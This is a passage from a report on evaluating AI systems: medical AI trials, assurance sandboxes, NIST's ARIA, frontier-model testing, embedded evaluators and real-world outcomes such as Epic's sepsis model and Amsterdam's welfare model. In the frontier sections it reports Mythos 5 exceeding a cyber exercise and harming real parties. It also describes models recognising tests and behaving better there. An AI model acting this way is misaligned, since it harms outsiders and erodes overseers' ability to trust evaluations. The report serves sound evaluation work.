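The Shell worked in both simulated and real consultations. The guardrail had a clear effect in the simulated consultations, but in the real ones its effect was not statistically significant, and notes with both safeguards did slightly worse than notes with the Shell alone. This was because the testers had typed a prompt into every simulated consultation, often one designed to mislead the model. Real doctors typed something in only about 15% of consultations and rarely tried to misuse the tool, so the guardrail usually had nothing to check. It may still be worth keeping for rare cases of deliberate misuse, but the simulation overstated its value in routine use.

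Tests with simulated consultations also slightly overstated the Shell's performance. With the Shell on, about 0.2% of the material in simulated notes was unsupported, compared with 1.1% in real notes. Real consultations involve interruptions, background noise and several people talking at once, and the simulated ones were much tidier.

In the table, 39% of unprotected notes had a flagged passage, but these passages were not necessarily dangerous errors. One recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the doctor had not given. A language model, GPT-5.2, judged which passages could influence a decision, so the doubts about AI judges also apply to these figures. MHRA concluded from Safe Summarisation's trial that such a judge is not sufficient as the only form of assurance.

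Octopath raised a different problem because it may be better than the pathologists it is compared with. It reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than they did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells were real. Suppose pathologists mark 100 cells on a set of slides, and the AI marks the same 100 plus 32 more. If the pathologists' answers count as the truth, 24% of the AI's detections are false alarms. If staining confirms 24 of the extra cells, only 6% are false alarms, and the pathologists missed 19% of the dividing cells. The 32% figure came up in a workshop as an illustration, so it does not establish that Octopath is more accurate, but it shows how much a result can depend on the choice of reference.

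### Human review that weakens over time

Most of the products relied on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. The MHRA warns that this safeguard can weaken, because people who get used to an accurate tool tend to check it less. This can cancel out an improvement in the tool. In a hypothetical case, a tool makes an error in 10% of notes and doctors catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of notes enter the patient's record with an error. If an update halves the tool's error rate to 5%, but doctors now trust it more and catch only half of the errors, the share of notes in the record with an error rises to 2.5%.

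The Airlock provides less evidence that clinicians' scrutiny fades than MHRA's wording suggests. Delegates at the workshops predicted that it would, but none of the published results cover the same clinicians for long enough to measure it. The trend in Glasgow comes closest to a measurement, but it has other possible explanations. Still, the prediction fits the findings of experiments on automation bias, and planning for it takes little effort.

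Participants suggested monitoring how long people spend reviewing a note and how much they edit it. Both are easy to log but hard to interpret, since a doctor who approves a note in ten seconds might have found it perfect or might not have read it. DeepX AI's team raised the possibility of reducing human checks in agreed stages as evidence of the tool's accuracy builds up. Whoever has to approve the reduction would then at least be able to see it.

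The comparison should also include the errors people make without AI. Some experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted they couldn't promise 99% accuracy in their own notes. They favoured judging errors by severity as well as number, which makes sense because one missing "not" can matter more than a dozen misspellings.

### What the independent evaluators found

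MHRA commissioned an outside evaluation of each round. For the pilot, a team from the University of Nottingham attended meetings and held 29 interview sessions with 25 people. Participants described the process as open and collaborative, but several companies felt the short timetable had kept them from examining their problem properly. Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated Phase 2 and found strong satisfaction with how MHRA ran it. The most consistent complaint was that the discussions had not yet produced clear guidance. Technical experts also thought tests should last 6 to 12 months, whereas the whole engagement with each company had taken about six months.

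Both teams evaluated the programme, not the products, so their reports provide no independent check on SmartGuideline's figure of zero or OncoFlow's figure of 90%. The reports also don't show whether taking part made any product safer.

The MHRA launched a third phase on 6 October 2026, and its *AI Airlock* page invites applications on how to monitor AI devices throughout their working lives. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) puts the funding at £1.2 million a year until 2029, which should allow longer trials. One trial could directly measure whether clinicians' scrutiny fades over time by slipping practice notes with known errors into their work every month for a year and counting how many errors they correct.

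## Outside testing of generative AI before release

The developers in the AI Airlock mostly tested their own products, but a hospital may put more trust in a tester with no stake in the sale. Among outside testers, specialist firms test finished applications such as OncoFlow, while government institutes and research groups test the large models that many applications use.

### Applications and the models inside them

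An application includes the model, its instructions, the documents it can search, its connections to other software, any filters, the screen and the people who use it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons to test the whole application. The tolerable error rate depends on the use, and is lower for a clinical tool than for a customer service chatbot. Connecting a model to existing data and systems also creates more points of failure.

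Suppose OncoFlow opens the right patient's letter 97% of the time, its model extracts every fact correctly from 98% of letters, and the software puts the facts in the right fields 99% of the time (these figures are invented). If the errors are independent, about 94% of summaries are correct. Testing the model alone would show a 2% error rate, but about 6% of the summaries the doctor receives would be wrong.

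An application can also be safer than the model it uses. In the Airlock, for example, the Shell filter made TORTUS's notes more reliable than the model's unfiltered drafts. Another company using the same model without the filter would not get that benefit.

The two kinds of test also often measure different things. A laboratory may test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, but the result won't help a hospital predict missed drug allergies. Likewise, a clean result for OncoFlow doesn't show what its model would do with other instructions and tools.

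### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. By May they had paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications listed in the foundation's pilot brochure include an airport's virtual assistant, a general health advisor, a tool that summarises medical reports and an assistant for money-laundering investigators.

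Human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to an account published by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Two testers quoted by the AI Verify Foundation help explain why. Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS found it easy to run tests and compute numbers, but hard to know which tests to run and what the numbers meant. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI was struck by how carefully companies have to define good behaviour as well as bad. For example, a rule that OncoFlow must not invent a drug is easy to write, but a rule that it should mention a clinical trial when a patient might qualify needs an oncologist to decide what "might" covers.

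After the pilot, IMDA consulted on a Starter Kit of voluntary testing guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the kit covered at that stage. The table gives possible tests for these risks in OncoFlow.

| Risk | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Compare every extracted fact with the letter it should have come from |
| Undesirable content | Ask for things the tool should refuse, such as insulting remarks about a patient |
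| Data disclosure | Add an invented patient to the records, then ask about her from an account that has no right to see them |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Put an instruction to the AI in a referral letter and see whether the tool obeys it |

These tests need different pass marks. A hospital might accept a few harmless extraction errors in a thousand letters but no disclosure of another patient's records. The four risks don't include explainability.

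The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. It is open to applications that are in use or intended for use and would add to what IMDA and the Foundation know about testing. The organisers introduce deployers to testers, and once the two sides agree terms, they have up to three months to test.

The name of IMDA's sandbox could mislead a buyer. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* explains that IMDA neither runs the tests nor provides an environment for them, and that regulators are not expected to offer regulatory certainty. Regulators may observe unless the participant objects, and the test results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester.

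Participants publish a case study. IMDA asks them to describe the application's architecture, the risks they considered, their methods and metrics, the thresholds that separated good results from bad, and the difficulties they had, but it doesn't ask for the results. The case study is useful to other companies planning their own tests. For example, a hospital could learn how a tester looked for hallucinations in a medical summariser, but might not learn how many the tester found.

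The deployer also chooses the tester and usually pays any fee, though IMDA is working towards covering part of it. A tester that hopes to be hired again has some reason to avoid the hardest tests.

### Three ways of testing one application

NIST has tried testing the same applications in several ways. Its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), held a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST (2025) describes three levels of testing:

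- Model testing: the application answers a fixed set of prompts. Despite the name, this tests the application, not the model underneath it.
- Red teaming: people try to make the application break its rules.
- Field testing: people use the application for an ordinary task and then fill in a questionnaire.

Each of the three tasks represented a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, much as another system might have to protect private or dangerous information. Meal Planner tested whether the application respected a user's diet, which represented the risks of personalisation. Pathfinder, a travel task, tested whether the application stated falsehoods with confidence. An application also broke the rules if it withheld information it was allowed to give, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

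Trained annotators judged the conversations, and NIST combined their labels with the testers' answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. NIST published these examples:

| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
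| Field testing, annotators only | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users only | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each one covers a different application doing a different task. Within each column, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels, and that level was different for each application. Someone who tested at only one level would have missed the worst result for two of the three applications.

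Application C looked much riskier on the fixed prompts than in ordinary use. The difference could be real, but there were only eight prompts for Meal Planner, all variations on a 4 July barbecue (for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy, for under $50), and eight others might have produced a very different score.

Users saw less risk than the annotators did in the travel and meal applications, and more in the TV application. A person who doesn't notice the gluten in a recipe has no reason to give the recipe a lower rating, so a satisfaction survey of doctors would be a poor way to find allergies that OncoFlow missed.

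The annotators were often unsure. Of 964 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no", 111 were "unable to determine", and the rest had no determination. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, 49 of 267 judgements were "yes" (18%). Neither share of "yes" judgements is an estimate of how often these applications fail in normal use, because the conversations include deliberate attacks.

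The stand-ins are probably the least certain part of the design. An application that reveals the ending of *Friends* may still protect medical records, particularly if its developer put more work into protecting them. NIST plans to work on weighting the indicators and on carrying measurement uncertainty through to the final score. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme does not certify anything.

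### Frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test these models mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Independent groups, including METR and Apollo Research, examine whether a model could complete long projects on its own or might work against its developer.

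Because these testers want to know what a model can do at its worst, they may ask for a version without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the company's cybersecurity safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. (AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests.)

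Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That is high for behaviour of this kind, but it comes from one challenge under permissive conditions, and nobody can convert it into a rate for ordinary customers.

Outside testers may have little access to a model. METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5 before release, sending it tasks through an interface and receiving a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions.

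The tasks were too easy to establish the limit of Mythos 5's abilities. If a model fails most of a set of hard tasks, testers can estimate a rough upper limit, but a model that does well might be slightly or far better than the set can measure. METR therefore also relied on other evidence, including the trend across earlier models, and judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The same month, METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a forum post on AI risk.

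Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader complaint about testing only the finished model. It gives three reasons:

- Some of the worst risks arise while the company uses the model internally, often long before release. A test of the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's systems earlier in 2026.
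- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs.
- The model may recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo's solution is to put evaluators inside the AI company. It had been preparing to offer that service, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its first two reasons are hard to dispute. A tester who has only an interface to a finished model cannot check how the company monitored an earlier one.

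### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted the idea in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic argues that outsiders should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions, because it can't publish everything relevant to safety without helping malicious users or competitors. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares three of these arrangements.

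| Assessor | Staff and time | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Company equipment and internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
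| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their full written reasoning, and selected internal tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can redact. Publication can also be delayed at OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI, includes "responsible disclosure periods" in its protocols. The company's earlier principles for assessors asked for time to fix problems before anyone published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is reasonable when a finding would help attackers, but a long one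 could mean that a model is in wide use before anyone outside learns of its faults.

OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's plan for METR to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

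The terms restrict what assessors can learn from staff as well as what they can publish. Apollo can't use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions.

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and the final report will list Transluce's requests and OpenAI's refusals. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

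OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values interviews because staff can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

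METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of deeper access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

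Readers of that assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR has less reason to play down a problem, but other researchers can't check the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the field is talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too early. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and even an assessor working inside a company has no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

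### METR's review of a risk report

Outsiders can assess Anthropic's argument that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. It divides its case into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because Anthropic's tests did not find it. Others are about whether safeguards would prevent harm if the models were misaligned.

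Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the embedded team. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

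METR agreed with the conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it, which affects how long the conclusion will hold. An argument that a model would not do harm could still apply to a more capable successor trained in the same way. But an argument that a model can't do much harm gets weaker with every improvement, and it depends on knowing what the model can do. METR's own tasks had been too easy to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities.

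A second review, this time with extensive access to non-public data, covered the risk that AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Models that recognise a test

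Test results support claims about a system in use only if it behaves the same way in testing and in use. A medical scan classifier can't distinguish a test image from a patient's, but a language model may detect signs of a test, such as oddly tidy company emails or a password left in a convenient place. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test result will be too favourable.

In a simple model of the problem, an AI system misbehaves in a share *m* of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the tester will measure a rate of

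*m* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose an old model and a new one both behave unsafely 10% of the time in use, but the old one recognises 20% of tests and the new one 70%, and both behave safely whenever they recognise a test. The tester would measure a rate of unsafe behaviour of 8% for the old model and 3% for the new one. The new model would appear much safer, although both behave unsafely equally often in use.

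The rule of three is also unreliable when a model recognises tests. Under the rule, 300 tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. If the model recognised 240 of them, only 60 provide evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 5%. If it recognised all 300, the results set no upper bound.

Testers can't simply correct for *r*, because it is hard to measure. Comparing a model's behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test is more informative than counting how often its written reasoning mentions being tested. Written reasoning often leaves out things that affected the answer, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A model may also remark that a task looks artificial and then behave as it would have anyway. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its joint work with OpenAI demonstrated that awareness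 of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour.

The possibility that models know they are being tested has already made one result hard to interpret. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the cybersecurity incident and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either could explain the test results, but only better training would make the models safer to use.

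Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that models' awareness of being evaluated is more common than the company believes. This possibility most threatens the claim that relies on tests having found no severe hidden misalignment.

One response is to make tests so similar to real use that the model has little to recognise. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for predicting a model's behaviour before release by simulating its deployment. According to a footnote in *The perilous state of frontier AI*, based on about 1.3 million conversations, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for many decisions. If the method predicts that a model will do something in 1 of 10,000 messages, for example, a typical true rate would be 1 in 6,700 or 1 in 15,000.

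The method also provides little information about faults that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a fault just below that rate could occur almost 500 times a day. Simulated chats may also be a poor guide to how agents behave when they work for hours with real tools, since those tools are harder to imitate realistically.

A hospital can avoid the problem more easily by running OncoFlow in shadow mode, because the letters are real and contain no artificial details for the model to detect.

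## How assessed systems performed in real use

Shadow mode is not quite real use, because nobody acts on the tool's output. Once people rely on a system, researchers can check every earlier assessment method by comparing its predictions with records of what happened.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | An outside team compares the system's outputs with what happened to another site's patients or applicants | Measures accuracy, not whether anyone benefited |
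| Field study | Researchers watch and interview the people who use the system | Covers few sites and produces few numbers |
| Pilot | An organisation uses the system on live cases for a limited time | Often has no comparison group |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the system | Takes years, and the system may change in the meantime |
| Recall data | Researchers count the products that companies had to correct or withdraw | Misses faults that nobody reports |

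Researchers and journalists tend to study systems they suspect of failing, so the published cases can't show how often systems fail. Suppose 10 of 100 systems fail in use, and researchers write about 8 of the failures and 9 of the 90 systems that work. Almost half of the published cases would then be failures, although only 10% of the systems failed. The success stories that suppliers and test facilities choose to publish have the opposite bias.

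### A sepsis alarm in US hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 validation of the model covering nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers measured 63%.

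In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model raised an alert for about 181 patients, including 22 of the 66 with sepsis, and missed the other 44.

The two AUCs differ mainly because Epic and the hospital counted different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well for predicting what a doctor already suspected. The hospital used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, considered Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

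Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A second Michigan study, from 2024, found that the model's accuracy fell to 53% when it could use only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Epic told Becker's that other organisations, using different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

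In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version performed better than the old one at all four. The table shows its results when each site set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

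| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score that triggers an alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time Epic's own figure, 83% to 86%, was a reasonable guide. But a hospital like Michigan's would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it copied Emory's alarm setting. The last row covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. The model gives no reliable score for them. If they count as missed, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

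The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives. Its results also don't apply to the more than 100 organisations that, according to Epic, were still using the original model in August 2025.

### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Google's system grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. An earlier validation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All of them were clear enough to grade, but nurses in clinics also have to deal with unclear photographs.

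Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. They also report that nurses had previously assessed each photograph themselves before sending it to an eye specialist, and that their skill at this varied. Adding AI could therefore help some clinics more than others, even if it performed identically in all of them.

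A larger study followed 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave results in real time, and a specialist checked every photograph. The system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. The study's procedure for unusable photographs was to refer the patient. This is safer than guessing, but it means some people with healthy eyes must make another trip because of a blurry picture.

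### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam did much of what the earlier sections recommend before it used Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its test results. Their story is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

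The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that people can read because it adds up separate contributions from its inputs. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted the consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer, and both approved. A council representing welfare recipients wanted the project stopped, arguing that the model was out of proportion to the problem because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

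To test for bias, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model that show how much a finding of bias depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
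| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the third shows that flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

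The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed the weights of past cases in its training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap in wrongful flags nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms, stated that the model was better than staff at selecting applications and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

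The live pilot ran until August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations than the old process and was barely better at finding applications that deserved one.

The City of Amsterdam gives a different account. It says the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports relied on totals the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. Lighthouse Reports also says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, any comparison of the model's performance with the caseworkers' involves different applicants at different times.

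The city had some reason to call the bias analysis inconclusive. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher among women would mean about 98 wrongful flags, and a gap of 18 could well be due to chance. The city could not tell whether the model was biased against women or fair to them.

The pilot revealed two problems that the earlier tests had missed. The correction for bias had worked on applications the city already had, but did not work on new ones. The model also flagged too many people. More than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess flags by raising the score that triggered them, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

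Choosing a readable model did not prevent either problem. Anyone could see how Smart Check scored an application, but its error rates in each group also depended on who applied and what investigators found. The readable design did help outsiders examine the system. For example, the journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would score her.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot. The project's manager had wanted to test it for about another year. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the system, pointed out that stopping meant returning to a manual process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased.

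Smart Check is well documented because the city was unusually open. In other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had fought for over a year to get similar material, so there may well be less public information about worse systems.

### Cleared medical devices and recalls

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k). The company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not have to test it prospectively on patients. The older product may have been cleared the same way, so a long chain of devices can rest on very little clinical evidence.

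*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 53.3% reported any study details, and six devices had a randomised trial. Only 4.5% reported the demographics of the people studied, so a hospital usually couldn't tell whether those people resembled its own patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is a more recent article whose title gives its main finding.

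Devices with less evidence seem to have more recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to US recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

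The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

Two other studies each covered 903 devices and 43 recalls, apparently the same ones. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that about 56% of the devices had a reported clinical study, but only 13 of the 43 recalled devices did. About 2.6% of devices with a study were therefore recalled, compared with about 7.5% of the rest.

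Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that devices with missing study information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. They accounted for each device's time on the market and other characteristics, and used a statistical method that shrinks effects with little data behind them. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true recall rate for devices with missing information could be much higher, the same or slightly lower.

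Even a precise association would not show that more testing prevents recalls. A company that runs clinical studies may also write better software, and that might explain its lower recall rate. Recalls also depend on how widely a product is used. If two products make the same error once in 100,000 scans, users will probably notice it sooner in the one that 500 hospitals use than in the one that five use. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, but not for how widely hospitals used each device. Greater use might also explain part of the difference between public and private companies.

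Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure. A careful company may recall a product over a fault that a careless one ignores. Lee and colleagues could not count faults that companies fixed with ordinary software updates. Some recalls involved physical hazards that a study of diagnostic accuracy would probably not have found. A stronger study would compare similar products before and after a change in the rules on testing.

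### A randomised trial of breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI as part of a complete screening service. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Lund University explains that in the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that decided whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening.

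| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. The trial used this measure because a screening service that overlooks dangerous tumours will have more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, so it passed narrowly.

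The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, with a smaller contribution from fewer interval cancers, which appear after screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or about 76 more. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or about 11 fewer.

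Because the researchers assigned the women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find. Many of the extra cancers detected would probably have surfaced after the follow-up period, and finding those early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds and death rates would help show how many were of each kind.

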